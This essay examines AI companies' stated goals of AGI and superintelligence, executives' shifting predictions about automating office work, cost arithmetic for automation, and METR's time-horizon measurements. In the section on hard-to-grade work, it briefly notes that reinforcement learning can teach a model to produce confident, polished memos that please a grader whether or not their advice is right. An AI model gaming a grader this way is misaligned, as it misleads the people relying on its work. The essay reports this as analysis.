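Microsoft's contract with OpenAI restricted it from pursuing AGI on its own until 28 October 2025. Nine days later, Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman announced a team to build what he called "humanist superintelligence". He meant very advanced AI that always works in the service of people, usually within a particular field and with limits on its autonomy. His examples were medical diagnosis, clean energy and an AI companion for everyone. He admitted that nobody had a reassuring answer for how to control systems designed to keep getting smarter than people.

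An expert system that can only make diagnoses is plausibly safer than a general agent. But a companion that helps with anything is almost by definition a general system, and Microsoft also sells general-purpose models, including OpenAI's, to its business customers. Suleyman's limits would be more credible if they applied to everything Microsoft sells.

When Musk launched xAI in July 2023, he said its aim was to understand the true nature of the universe. He argued that an AI devoted to curiosity and truth would protect humanity because it would find people interesting. But interest is poor protection, since scientists experiment on laboratory mice they find interesting. After SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026, Musk described the joint mission as building a "sentient sun" to understand the universe and extend consciousness to the stars.

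In August 2025 Musk announced a project named Macrohard, a joke about Microsoft. He reasoned that AI should be able to simulate a software company entirely, since such companies make no physical products. This was an unusually direct statement of a plan to automate a whole firm of knowledge workers.

### DeepSeek and Alibaba

Chinese companies have been the least hesitant to use the term AGI. Liang Wenfeng, who founded DeepSeek, told the Chinese business outlet 36Kr in 2023 and 2024 that the company's goal was AGI, that research came before products, and that the work was largely motivated by curiosity. He also defended publishing models openly, partly because it attracts talent. DeepSeek has published much less than its American rivals about what could go wrong, so outsiders have little to compare its conduct with.

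Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, made AGI the company's primary goal in February 2025, when Alibaba announced plans to spend about $53 billion on AI and cloud computing over three years. In September he called AGI a certainty, but only a starting point for Alibaba's new ultimate goal, superintelligence that could improve itself and surpass people. Alibaba rents out computing power, so it gains from persuading customers that they will soon need far more of it.

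### Mechanize

In *Announcing Mechanize Inc*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) said that Mechanize, a San Francisco start-up, aimed to enable "the full automation of the economy", a goal that the larger companies avoid stating or deny. They were betting that most of AI's value would come from ordinary labour rather than from Amodei's "geniuses". Mechanize's website gives software engineering as its current focus and the automation of all valuable work as its long-term goal.

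Mechanize builds simulated workplaces and sells them to the leading AI laboratories rather than training models itself. A laboratory places a model in one of these environments and gives it a task, such as adding a feature to a program or finding a bug. Software grades the result, and the grade is used as a reward in training, which makes the model more likely to repeat what worked. The founders want the environments to cover whole jobs, including coordinating with other people, handling interruptions and working for long periods without a clear standard of success.

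This business makes Mechanize look less different from its customers. According to Tech Newsday's *San Francisco Firm Says It Out Loud*, Mechanize keeps its customers' names confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether they include companies that have disavowed full automation. The training is the same whether a developer hopes to assist programmers or replace them, and a model that learns to fix bugs unaided can do so in either case.

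### The reasons for building it

The companies defend their aims with three main arguments. One is that AI will bring cures and abundance. This is probably the argument they believe most sincerely, and if Amodei is even half right about medicine, many people would die because of a delay. Barnett made the economic version of the argument bluntly when asked about the ethics of automating all labour. Tech Newsday reported his reply that if society became much wealthier, that would outweigh "the downsides of people losing their jobs".

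Society can become wealthier on average while many of its members become poorer. People who live by selling their labour gain from full automation only if someone shares the proceeds with them, and Tech Newsday found that Mechanize had no detailed plan for that. Altman wrote in April that governments may need to consider new economic models, which leaves them the hardest part of the promise, sharing the wealth.

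The cures also don't clearly require AGI. AlphaFold, for example, is not a general system. Hassabis himself has said that, given the choice, he would have kept AI in the laboratory for longer and done more work like AlphaFold. Even Mechanize has published an essay titled "Medical AI isn't the bottleneck to medical progress". New drugs need human trials, which take years however capable the drug's designer is. A defender of AGI can answer that a general system would also design better trials and find new uses for old drugs. That may well be true, but it is an argument for building AI scientists and gives little reason to automate office work such as payroll.

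The second argument is that somebody will build AGI anyway. Amodei relies on it, and so did Musk when he launched xAI, four months after signing an open letter that called for a pause. Musk said he would stop advanced AI if he could, but that this wasn't realistic. OpenAI had claimed in 2023 that stopping the technology forever was neither possible nor desirable.

Mechanize has made the most extreme version of the case, in an essay that Drago's *Technocalvinism* quotes at length and attacks. The company argued that technology depends mainly on physical constraints and economic incentives, since societies that had no contact with each other invented many of the same things. It said people can give up a technology such as nuclear power because they have substitutes, but nuclear weapons had none and spread despite efforts to stop them. It predicted that AI that replaces workers will eventually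 outcompete AI that assists them, and concluded that the only real choice is whether to hasten this or wait for others to do it.

Drago, who co-founded the start-up Workshop Labs, replied that the Aztecs put wheels on toys but never used them for transport, and that governments made renewable energy competitive by funding it long before it was profitable. The Aztec example is weak because wheeled transport did eventually reach Mexico. Renewable energy is a better example because it shows that people can change the order in which technologies become competitive, which matters if society needs time to prepare. Drago also noted that Mechanize was recruiting, which is odd if the outcome it is working toward is inevitable. In *Jan Kulveit's Shortform*, Kulveit objected that the argument leaves out the possibility that humanity gets better at acting together.

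A company also can't use the argument from inevitability to avoid blame for harm from AGI while claiming credit for bringing the cures sooner, because both depend on whether its work affects when AGI arrives. Mechanize wants to realise the benefits "as soon as possible", so it evidently believes that its work affects the timing. OpenAI weakened its own version of the argument in June, when Altman and Pachocki proposed an international organisation that could slow frontier development when necessary. If that is feasible, the pace is at least partly a choice.

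The third argument is that people who care about safety have to be at the frontier to influence it. OpenAI made this argument in its Charter, and Anthropic makes it today. It has some merit, because researchers can't study how the most capable models misbehave without access to them, and OpenAI wrote in 2023 that its best safety work had come from working with its most capable models.

But the same reasoning has produced several competitors. Musk and Altman helped found OpenAI partly because they worried about Google's lead. Some of OpenAI's staff left to found Anthropic because they wanted a stronger emphasis on safety, and Musk later started xAI because he distrusted the others. Each newcomer gave the rest another reason to hurry. A safety strategy, unlike an ordinary business strategy, would include a condition under which the company would stop. The Charter had such a condition, so its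 absence from the April principles matters. Anthropic intends to slow down only alongside its rivals, which is reasonable for a single firm, but every firm could hold that position without any of them slowing down.

### The retreat from the word "AGI"

During 2025 and 2026 several executives distanced themselves from the term "AGI". Gizmodo's *Will 2026 Be the Year That the AI Industry Stops Crowing About 'AGI'?* collected examples. Altman complained that the term wasn't very useful, Amodei said he had always disliked it, and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, called it outdated. Marc Benioff, who runs the software company Salesforce, compared the marketing of AGI to hypnosis. Nadella doubted that anyone would soon reach AGI as Microsoft's contract defined it.

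AI companies have raised their stated aim from AGI to superintelligence. Gizmodo reported the industry's explanation, that researchers now have loftier goals, but preferred a simpler one, that the companies have realised large language models can't reach AGI. Gizmodo's explanation has held up poorly, because models kept improving quickly through 2026 and the companies raised their aims when they might have lowered them. The new term isn't evidence of success either, since a company can adopt it without making progress.

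Contracts explain part of the retreat from the term "AGI." While the AGI clause was in force, any claim by OpenAI to have reached AGI had financial consequences, and the companies amended the deal the day after Altman published his April principles. But Anthropic had no such clause, and its chief executive was already avoiding the term in 2024. Public opinion is another likely cause. Many people associate AGI with a machine that takes their job, so companies may prefer a phrase like "personal superintelligence," which suggests a machine that works for them. That would explain Meta's "invention, not automation" and OpenAI's June note.

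The retreat from the term "AGI" was also less complete than the headlines suggested. Google DeepMind, DeepSeek and Alibaba had kept the term in 2025, and OpenAI's *Ten years* (2025), published that December, still described a path toward AGI. Altman and Pachocki used the term six times in June, three times as often as Altman had in April. By then it had acquired a second meaning, a "personal AGI" that OpenAI could give to every person on Earth. An assistant might be sold under that name long before any system met the Charter's definition.

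## What it means to say knowledge work is automatable

A prediction that AI will "automate" office work can mean at least four different things:

- Capability: AI can do a task to the required standard.
- Cost: using AI for the task is cheaper than paying a person, once the firm has counted the checking and the mistakes.
- Adoption: firms actually use AI for the task.
- Displacement: people lose jobs or paid hours because AI does their work.

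Strictly speaking, a task is automatable once AI can do it, even if nobody ever uses AI for it. Each claim on the list can be true of a task even if all the claims below it are false.

### When automation pays

Suppose that reviewing a supplier's contract costs $50 when a person does it by hand. An AI attempt costs $1 and succeeds 80% of the time. Somebody checks every result, and a person redoes the failures from scratch. The firm always pays for the attempt and the check, and one time in five it also pays the full $50:

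expected cost = attempt + checking + (failure rate × cost by hand)

If checking costs $15, the total is 1 + 15 + 0.2 × 50 = $26, so automation saves money. If checking costs $45, because the checker has to reread nearly the whole contract, the total is $56 and the firm is better off without AI. The AI is equally capable in both cases. The firm breaks even when checking costs $39.

| Attempt | Checking | Success rate | Expected cost | Cheaper than $50 by hand? |
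|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $15 | 80% | $26.00 | Yes |
| $1 | $45 | 80% | $56.00 | No |
| $1 | $45 | 95% | $48.50 | Barely |
| $30 | $15 | 80% | $55.00 | No |

A better model saves little when checking is expensive. Raising the success rate from 80% to 95% saves $7.50, and even a perfect model would cost $46 if the firm kept checking its work. A free model would save only another dollar. Faster checking would save far more, which is one reason AI is better suited to programming, where software can test the result, than to much other office work. The last row of the table is closer to the case of an agent that works for hours and uses a lot of computing power.

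The example also assumes that the checker catches every failure. Suppose it misses one failure in ten, or 2% of all contracts. With checking at $15, the firm spends 1 + 15 + 0.18 × 50 = $25 per contract, plus 2% of whatever an undetected mistake costs. Automation stops saving money once such a mistake costs more than $1,250, and a bad clause in a supply contract could easily cost that much. But people make mistakes too, and if the person working by hand also missed something serious in 2% of contracts, mistakes would cost about the same either way and would hardly affect the choice.

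### From a cheaper task to a lost job

Firms don't always use AI that works and would save money. *Sam Altman and Dario Amodei are both walking back* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes how Altman handed his Slack and email replies to AI, then went back to writing them himself. He said people care about their interactions with one another. He didn't want AI to write the replies, even though it could presumably write most of them for less than an hour of a chief executive's time costs.

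Firms also adopt AI before they know whether it is worth the cost. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic dig in against each other on AI jobs apocalypse* (2026) reported that Uber's technology chief had used up his 2026 budget on AI, and that a few weeks later its chief operating officer called the costs "harder to justify". Heavy use of AI is therefore weak evidence that it saves money, at least in the first year or two.

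Even when a firm uses AI and saves money, job losses depend on demand. In the $26 example, $25 still goes to people, with $15 for checking and an average of $10 for redoing failures. That is half the $50 of labour each contract used to need. Total paid hours therefore fall by half if the firm reviews the same number of contracts, but stay the same if cheaper reviews lead customers to order twice as many.

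Economists call the optimistic version of this the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who noticed that more efficient steam engines led people to burn more coal. Amodei applied the idea to office work in May 2026. If AI automates 90% of a job, he said, "then everyone does the 10%", which expands to fill their time and makes them about ten times as productive. But for everyone to keep their job at the same hours, customers must buy ten times as much. That is conceivable for software but hard to imagine for tax returns, since most people need only one a year.

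The evidence so far is mixed. A study by the payments company Ramp and the workforce data firm Revelio Labs found that employment grew about 10% faster at the firms that spent the most on AI than at similar firms that hadn't adopted it, according to 凤凰网's *美国科技巨头态度突变* (2026), a Chinese summary of a *Wall Street Journal* article. Firms that are growing for other reasons also have more money for AI, so AI may not have caused the difference. Rogelberg reports that Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, has noted that radiologists' jobs held steady or increased as AI spread, even though their work looked vulnerable to automation. Clara Shih, a former executive at Salesforce and Meta, once expected her products to free customer-support workers for more demanding tasks, but she told Platformer that this had "primarily not been true".

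People can also lose their jobs because of AI without AI doing their work. Meta laid off nearly 8,000 employees in 2026 after projecting at least $125 billion of capital spending on AI. Sophia Velastegui, formerly Microsoft's chief AI officer, told Axios that layoffs can offset the cost of AI and that AI was becoming the convenient explanation for any staff cut. Layoffs that help fund AI spending are not evidence that AI can do the jobs that were cut.

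### The main predictions

Amodei made the best-known job prediction in a May 2025 interview for Axios' *Behind the Curtain*. Axios reported him as saying that within one to five years AI "could wipe out" half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment up to between 10% and 20%. The wording is Axios's summary, not a direct quotation, but Amodei has since stood by it. The prediction is about job displacement, and its window runs from May 2026 to May 2030. Because of the word "could", it would not be strictly refuted even if neither change happened by then.

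At Davos in January 2026, Amodei said AI might be better than people at everything in perhaps one to two years, according to the World Economic Forum's transcript. He expected job losses to lag behind the technology because labour markets adapt, as they did when farm workers moved into factories, but he worried that AI would eventually improve too fast for people to keep up. He also guessed that models might be six to 12 months away from doing "most, maybe all" of what software engineers do.

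In February 2026 Suleyman told the *Financial Times* that AI would reach "human-level performance on most, if not all, professional tasks". He listed lawyers, accountants, project managers and marketing staff, and added that "most of those tasks will be fully automated" in 12 to 18 months, a remark also quoted in The Decoder's *Microsoft AI CEO*. His remark about performance is a claim about capability, but his remark about full automation, read literally, is also a claim about adoption, because a task isn't fully automated if people still do it. He didn't mention job losses in either remark.

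Altman's predictions are less precise. In June 2025 he said on a podcast that "a lot of jobs will go away" and that people had always found new things to do, but he gave no number or date. *Sam Altman says not even the CEO’s job is safe from AI* (Angelo, 2026) reports his speech in New Delhi the following February. Altman said superintelligence would at some point be better at running a major company than any executive, "certainly me", and that early versions might be only a couple of years away. He also said that by the end of 2028 data centres could contain more of the world's intellectual capacity than exists outside them, but didn't explain how this would be measured.

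Hassabis was more cautious. In Davos he kept to his earlier estimate of a 50% chance that AI would have all of people's cognitive capabilities by the end of the decade. He thought AI might begin to affect junior jobs and internships in 2026, but that new and perhaps better jobs would also appear over the next five years or so. *Microsoft AI chief gives it 18 months* (Angelo, 2026) reports that Musk, at the same meeting, thought AGI could arrive as early as 2026. That was three years sooner than he had predicted when he launched xAI.

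| Speaker and date | Prediction | Kind of claim | Deadline | How it stood in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zuckerberg, January 2025 | AI that is "a sort of mid-level engineer" able to write code, "probably in 2025" | Capability | End of 2025 | Roughly right, perhaps some months late |
| Amodei, May 2025 | Half of entry-level white-collar jobs could go; unemployment of 10–20% | Displacement | May 2026 to May 2030 | Open; US unemployment was about 4% |
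| Altman, June 2025 | "A lot of jobs will go away" | Displacement | None | Altman said in May 2026 that he had expected more effect by then |
| Amodei, January 2026 | Models might do "most, maybe all" of software engineers' work | Capability and adoption | July 2026 to January 2027 | Partly met; agents often finished day-long tasks, but people still set goals and checked much of the work |
| Hassabis, January 2026 | First effects on junior jobs | Displacement | End of 2026 | Plausible; hiring of young workers had weakened in some exposed jobs |
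| Hassabis, January 2026 | 50% chance of AI with all human cognitive capabilities | Capability | End of the decade | Not yet due |
| Musk, January 2026 | AGI could arrive as early as 2026 | Capability | None; 2026 is the earliest date | Not met under the stricter definitions, though he allowed for a later date |
| Suleyman, February 2026 | Most professional tasks done on a computer "fully automated" | Capability and adoption | February to August 2027 | Not yet due; people still supervised complex work |
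| Altman, February 2026 | Early superintelligence; more intellectual capacity inside data centres than outside | Capability | About 2028 | Not yet due |

Zuckerberg's forecast, made on Joe Rogan's podcast, is the only one in the table whose final deadline has passed. Within weeks of that deadline, Amodei described engineers at Anthropic who no longer wrote code themselves and only edited what the model produced. So this capability forecast was fairly accurate, while little evidence yet supports the displacement forecasts.

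Journalists often overstate these predictions. The headline of Angelo's article on Suleyman used the phrase "all white-collar work", although Suleyman had said "most" tasks. Rogelberg left out "entry-level" and wrote that Amodei's prediction covered 50% of white-collar jobs, and Mousicos (2026), in *AI Leaders Move Away From Job Loss Narrative*, wrote that Amodei thought AI could wipe out all of them.

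A scenario describes what would follow from certain assumptions, but it too is easy to mistake for a prediction. *How AI could wipe out one in five white-collar jobs* (Jassem, 2026) covers three levels of disruption that Anthropic outlined for the American job market, though publishing them did not commit Anthropic to any of them. Losing one in five white-collar jobs over four years may be more drastic than Amodei's figure of half of entry-level jobs, which would equal a fifth of all white-collar jobs only if 40% of them were entry-level.

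### The change of tone in mid-2026

Amodei made his remark about the remaining 10% on 5 May 2026, at an Anthropic event where he shared the stage with Jamie Dimon, the head of JPMorgan Chase. Fortune (2026) described it as a notable change for one of Silicon Valley's most prominent pessimists about jobs. Amodei still mentioned layoffs. He said companies could do the same work with fewer resources or do more with the same resources, but that doing more "requires creativity".

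Three weeks later Altman told the head of Commonwealth Bank of Australia that he had been "pretty wrong" about AI's economic impact and was "delighted" about it. He had expected more entry-level office jobs to be gone by then. According to 凤凰网, he thought the industry had been roughly right about the technology but badly wrong about its effects on society and the economy. He therefore withdrew a claim about job displacement while keeping the claims about capability. He also said the danger might still materialise.

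Windows Central's *Microsoft AI chief backtracks on job loss fears* (2026) quotes Suleyman telling The Verge in June, "I said 'tasks'", which "does not mean jobs". He was right about his wording, and the critics who accused him of predicting the end of white-collar jobs had misread him. But he also weakened the claim by saying that tasks would "increasingly become digitized, automated". That forecast drops "most", "fully" and the deadline, and it would have been true in almost any year since the spreadsheet was invented.

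Anthropic's change of tone was partial and brief. In the same week as Altman's admission, Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah told a conference at the Vatican that AI might well displace human labour "at very large scale". In an essay published around 10 June, Amodei wrote that "significant enduring job loss" might be "an intrinsic property of the technology", as Business Today (2026) quotes him. Anthropic was a little milder in *A policy framework for AI’s impact on work* (2026), from the same month, writing that it was "not seeking job displacement" but that some might be unavoidable, and that it couldn't say how much.

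In July, Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, disagreed with its chief executive, Dario Amodei, writing that he did not expect AI to make unemployment noticeably higher within a year (Lichtenberg 2026, *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why*). No occupation in the O*NET database had all of its tasks handled by Claude, and complex work still needed people to direct the AI and catch its errors. In December, EconoTimes' *Amodei Says Employment Risks May Shape U.S. AI Deployment Pace* reported Amodei's view that the risk to jobs might affect how fast the United States deploys AI.

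Amodei's statements in May and June are compatible if he expects a productivity boom followed by lasting job losses. As long as people still do a tenth of the job, that tenth can grow. If AI later learns to do that part too, people will have no part of the job left to expand. But if this is his view, he should say how long he expects the boom to last.

### Why the tone changed

The most cynical explanation is the coming share offerings, which Rogelberg's headline hints at. In May, OpenAI and Anthropic were both reportedly preparing to go public at valuations of about $1 trillion. The wording of Anthropic's prospectus fits this explanation. In a passage quoted in *The AI Jobpocalypse Isn’t Nigh* (Scherer, 2026), Anthropic values the world's knowledge work at more than $40 trillion a year and describes AI's potential to make knowledge workers "meaningfully more productive". Scherer takes this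 to mean that AI could perform virtually all of that work, but the passage doesn't go that far.

The share offerings are a poor general explanation, though. Microsoft has been public for decades, so they can't explain Suleyman's case. Investors might also pay more for a company that could replace half of all office staff than for one that sells a helpful tool. Amodei went back to predicting lasting job losses in the same month that Anthropic announced its draft filing.

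New evidence better explains why Altman changed his mind. He had expected to see an effect by 2026, and economists found little. Executives who had no AI company to take public also changed their minds. In surveys by the consultancy EY-Parthenon, the share of chief executives who expected AI investment to cause large job cuts fell from about 46% in January 2025 to 20% in May 2026. But the evidence doesn't explain the timing. The labour market had looked just as calm in January, when Amodei discussed it in Davos and kept his prediction, and by May the one-to-five-year period he had predicted had only just begun.

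Public and political hostility is the explanation that best fits the timing and the range of people. The Wall Street Journal article that 凤凰网 summarises cites a poll in which only about 30% of Democrats and half of Republicans wanted the United States to speed up AI innovation as much as possible, compared with 77% of technology founders. Suleyman made his clarification in an interview that also covered bad polling and political pushback, according to the notes to The Verge's *Microsoft AI chief thinks superintelligence is near, but won't take your job*. David Autor, a labour economist at MIT, thought executives might have noticed that the job market wasn't collapsing, and might also have realised that saying their product will destroy the economy is bad for business.

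Both of Autor's reasons probably applied, and hostility most likely determined the timing, but it didn't push everyone towards reassurance. Amodei wrote in June that he was not trying to be a "prophet of doom" and wanted governments and companies to have time to adapt, Fortune reported. He proposed taxing AI companies to fund a universal basic income if AI permanently reduced the demand for labour, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic CEO Floats Tax on AI Firms to Fund Universal Income* (2026). A company that expects public anger can play down the job losses or offer to help pay for them, and within six weeks Amodei had done both to some extent.

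## The argument that most knowledge work can be automated

Executives who predict that AI will do most knowledge work rarely set out their reasoning in full. A fair reconstruction has four premises:

1. AI will keep improving at about the rate of recent years.
2. Knowledge work consists of tasks done through a computer, and developers can specify these tasks, let a model practise them and grade the results.
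3. Running AI will cost less than paying wages for the same work.
4. The same methods will overcome whatever obstacles remain.

If all four are true, AI will be able to do most knowledge work more cheaply than people. It doesn't follow that firms will adopt AI quickly or that people will lose their jobs.

### Improvement on trend

In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models of many sizes and found that the error in predicting text fell smoothly as the models, the data and the computing power grew. Companies could therefore estimate how much better a bigger model would be before they paid for it. But each further reduction of about 11% in the error takes ten times as much computing power as the one before, and no one can tell from a lower error which jobs the model will be able to do.

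Since about 2024, much of the improvement has come from reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, the same reward-based training that Mechanize builds its simulated workplaces for. The checker might be software tests or a program that verifies mathematical proofs. Nobody has to write out the solutions, so the model can practise on a huge number of problems and find methods that no person showed it.

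Reinforcement learning has so far sped up progress without producing a sudden leap. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, found progress perhaps 50% faster than the historical rate, with no very large jumps. He had seen reasonable arguments for a faster pace, with models handling eight-hour programming tasks by August 2025.

The usual measure of this progress is the time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that an AI completes at a set success rate, usually 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It runs each model six times on every task and fits a curve to the results:

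log-odds of success = a − b × log₂(human time in minutes)

A more capable model has a higher a, and b measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Success and failure are equally likely when the log-odds are zero, so the 50% horizon is 2^(a/b) minutes. If a = 8 and b = 1, the horizon is 256 minutes, a little over four hours, and the model would succeed on about 12% of tasks four times as long. The horizon measures how hard a task is for people, not how long the AI spends working, which is usually much shorter.

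METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) estimated that AI models' time horizon had doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. GPT-4's horizon was under four minutes, and that of Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025, was more than five hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements on 20 November with longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reported that the horizon was doubling roughly every 3.6 months and that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

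If that rate continues, the horizon will reach a working year of 2,000 hours in about 20 months, or mid-2028. At the older rate of one doubling every seven months, it would take until early 2030. The forecaster Ajeya Cotra had expected slower progress. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* gives her median guess for the end of 2026 as 24 hours, with a high estimate of around 40. One model had reached about 12 hours by February, and the best were at about 40 by November.

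The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than any single estimate. In January, METR had measured how long people took on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the rest. In May, it warned that time horizon estimates above 16 hours were unreliable with its tasks at the time. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis under different assumptions about how long people take. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons themselves too long or too short by a factor of 2.3.

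Equal proportional increases in the time horizon also aren't equally hard. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) replaced METR's straight-line relationship between difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a flexible curve. It found that tasks that take humans two to 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI, so going from three minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. That makes some of the earlier growth less impressive. But the best models passed 30 minutes long ago, so this flat stretch can't explain the growth of 2026, and the paper doesn't dispute that the growth has been exponential.

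Progress could still slow because of how companies divide their computing power. If reinforcement learning uses 2% of a company's training compute, the company can increase it 25-fold before it takes up half. After that, reinforcement learning can grow little faster than total training compute. The essay *METR Time Horizons* attributes the recent acceleration to this kind of increase in reinforcement learning's share and predicts a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. METR's November figure showed no clear sign of a slowdown.

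A bigger worry is that progress on METR's tasks may overstate progress on ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared estimates extrapolated from METR's chart with data that OpenAI and Google published about research tasks inside their companies. At an 80% success rate, the estimated time horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Some critics answered that part of the work may have been impossible. If 15% of tasks are impossible, an AI has to succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. Impossible tasks could explain some of the gap, but a good deal of it is probably due to METR's tasks being much tidier than real work.

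### LeCun's objection

Yann LeCun, who won a Turing Award for his work on neural networks, argued in January that language models will never reach humanlike intelligence because they can't build a "world model", which would predict what is likely to happen next and connect causes to effects (Kahn, 2026, *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*). Without one, he said, an agent can't foresee the consequences of its actions and so can't plan. In his view, language models have succeeded because "language is easy". They can pass the bar exam, but there are still no domestic robots or fully self-driving cars. LeCun left Meta to found a company that is developing an alternative, so he has a commercial interest in this argument, as his opponents have in theirs.

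The objection is stronger for robots than for office work. An agent that changes a program doesn't have to predict the exact effects, because it can test the change and undo it if necessary. LeCun said he couldn't imagine agents working without being able to predict consequences. Since then, agents have completed software tasks that take people a week, so either they can predict well enough for this purpose or they don't need to. But some office decisions are hard to test or undo. A firm that threatens to sue its main supplier can't simply restore the relationship if the threat backfires.

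Demis Hassabis also thought in January that today's systems were "nowhere near" AGI and that one or two more breakthroughs might be necessary. Kahn reports that Hassabis listed the missing abilities as learning from a few examples, learning continuously, better long-term memory, and better reasoning and planning. This threatens the first premise less than it might seem, because a trend can continue through repeated breakthroughs, and reinforcement learning on checkable problems was arguably one. But nobody can predict when a breakthrough will come, so Hassabis's list is a good reason to be less certain about dates.

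### Tasks that developers can specify, practise and grade

An office worker may do a whole job through a screen, reading messages and figures and responding by typing and clicking. A developer can record what the worker sees and does, and let a model practise in a simulated office like those Mechanize sells. Surgery is much harder to practise this way because each attempt takes a long time and may need a patient.

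Programming is the strongest example in support of the second premise. The instructions are in writing, the work is already done in software, and tests can check the result within seconds. The rest of office work would probably be automated in the same way if it resembled programming, but it differs in at least three respects.

One difficulty is tacit knowledge. The philosopher Michael Polanyi observed in 1966 that people know more than they can tell. An accounts clerk may know which client always pays late and which manager expects a phone call before bad news arrives by email, without ever having written it down. METR tries to keep such knowledge out of its tasks so that the comparison between people and AI is fair. A two-hour task is therefore one that would take a new hire or a freelancer about two hours. Someone who already knew the project would often need less time, so an eight-hour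 horizon doesn't mean that AI can replace a day of an experienced employee's work.

Tacit knowledge is a weaker objection than it used to be. When programmers had to write every rule, they couldn't automate anything that nobody could explain. Language models learn from examples, so they can translate idioms without anyone stating the rules. Their main difficulty is with knowledge that was never recorded. A firm could record more by giving an AI access to its calls and meetings, if the staff accepted this. The AI would also have to remember what it learned, which is where the abilities Hassabis identified as missing matter. An employee gets better at a job over several months, while a model normally stays the same after training and relies on notes.

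Unclear goals are another difficulty. A manager may ask for "something better" for a client meeting and not know what she wants until she sees a draft. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their results dropped substantially when it judged the work as a whole rather than with an automatic test. A program may pass every test and still be too badly organised for colleagues to maintain. Agents can partly compensate by asking questions and producing several drafts. Each draft takes little time or money to produce, so a vague instruction is less of a problem than it would be with a human assistant, although somebody still has to read the drafts.

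The most serious difficulty is work that is hard to grade. Reinforcement learning can reward only what the grader recognises as good. If a grader prefers confident and well-formatted memos, the model will learn to write them, whether or not their advice is right. Some results also arrive too late. A company may need three years to find out whether a strategy worked, and even then it has only one result, which may have been due to luck.

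Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of METR's new tests of judgment. In one, models had to design evaluations that METR could use in its own research, and METR's staff found none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, wasn't surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks. Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) reports that no model doing the research group Epoch AI's own work met its standard for employees.

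There are signs of improvement even here. Faisal reports that METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, while a year earlier every model had been "clearly below the bar". Developers can also have experts write detailed marking schemes and use other models to apply them, which works best where judging work is easier than doing it, as is often the case with writing. Skills that a model learns on checkable problems, such as noticing its own mistakes, may also carry over to other work, though how far is still unknown. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* says models are already good enough for plenty of valuable knowledge work, but finds it unclear which tasks they will master next outside code and command-line work.

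Much office work is easier to grade than philosophy. An accountant can check whether an invoice matches an order or whether a tax return adds up. The second premise is therefore plausible for a large share of tasks, though those tasks may account for a smaller share of pay, since employers often pay more for judgment that is hard to assess.

### Cost compared with wages

Software is cheap to copy, so once a company has trained a model, it pays mainly for the chips and electricity to run it. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the price of reaching a fixed level of performance was falling by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the task. Wages don't fall like that, so AI that costs more than a person this year may soon cost much less.

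But firms don't keep buying the same performance. They give agents longer tasks, let them make several attempts and have other agents check the work, all of which uses more computing. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that AI researchers were spending as much as $23,000 a day on coding agents. At that rate, 250 working days would cost $5.75 million, far more than almost any office worker earns. These are the heaviest users, and they presumably get more than one person's work for the money. Their bills are a poor guide to the cost of automating a payroll department, but they show that the most capable AI can be expensive.

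The total supply of computing is another limit. Suppose AI took over the work of 80 million American office workers, each working 2,000 hours a year, and the computing for each hour of work cost $5. That is less than any of them earns per hour, but the total would be $800 billion a year, more than six times what Meta planned to invest in 2026. At 50 cents an hour, it would be $80 billion. So even if the price makes sense for one firm, the whole economy may not be able to switch to AI until companies have built enough chips, data centres and power stations, which takes years.

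Scarce computing could also protect some jobs that AI does well. Suppose an hour of computing earns a company $200 designing chips but only $40 doing payroll, and a payroll clerk costs $25 an hour. If there isn't enough computing for both, chip designers will bid its price up towards $200, and the clerk will keep the job even if the AI is better at it. Economists call this comparative advantage. But as the supply of computing grows, its price falls towards the cost of producing it, and eventually the clerk can't charge more than the AI does. Computing limits are therefore a good reason to expect automation to take longer, but a weak reason to think it won't happen.

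### The remaining obstacles

The best support for the fourth premise is that language models have overcome past obstacles. They used to fail at arithmetic, then at long programs and then at research mathematics, and variations on the same methods overcame each difficulty. But developers tend to begin with the problems that suit their methods, so the remaining problems may be harder because those methods suit them less well. Two simple calculations give some idea of how much a small remaining weakness could matter.

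The first is about reliability over long tasks. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and nobody corrects its mistakes, its chance of completing a 100-step task is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. It would need 99.3% reliability per step to succeed half the time, and 99.99% to succeed 99% of the time.

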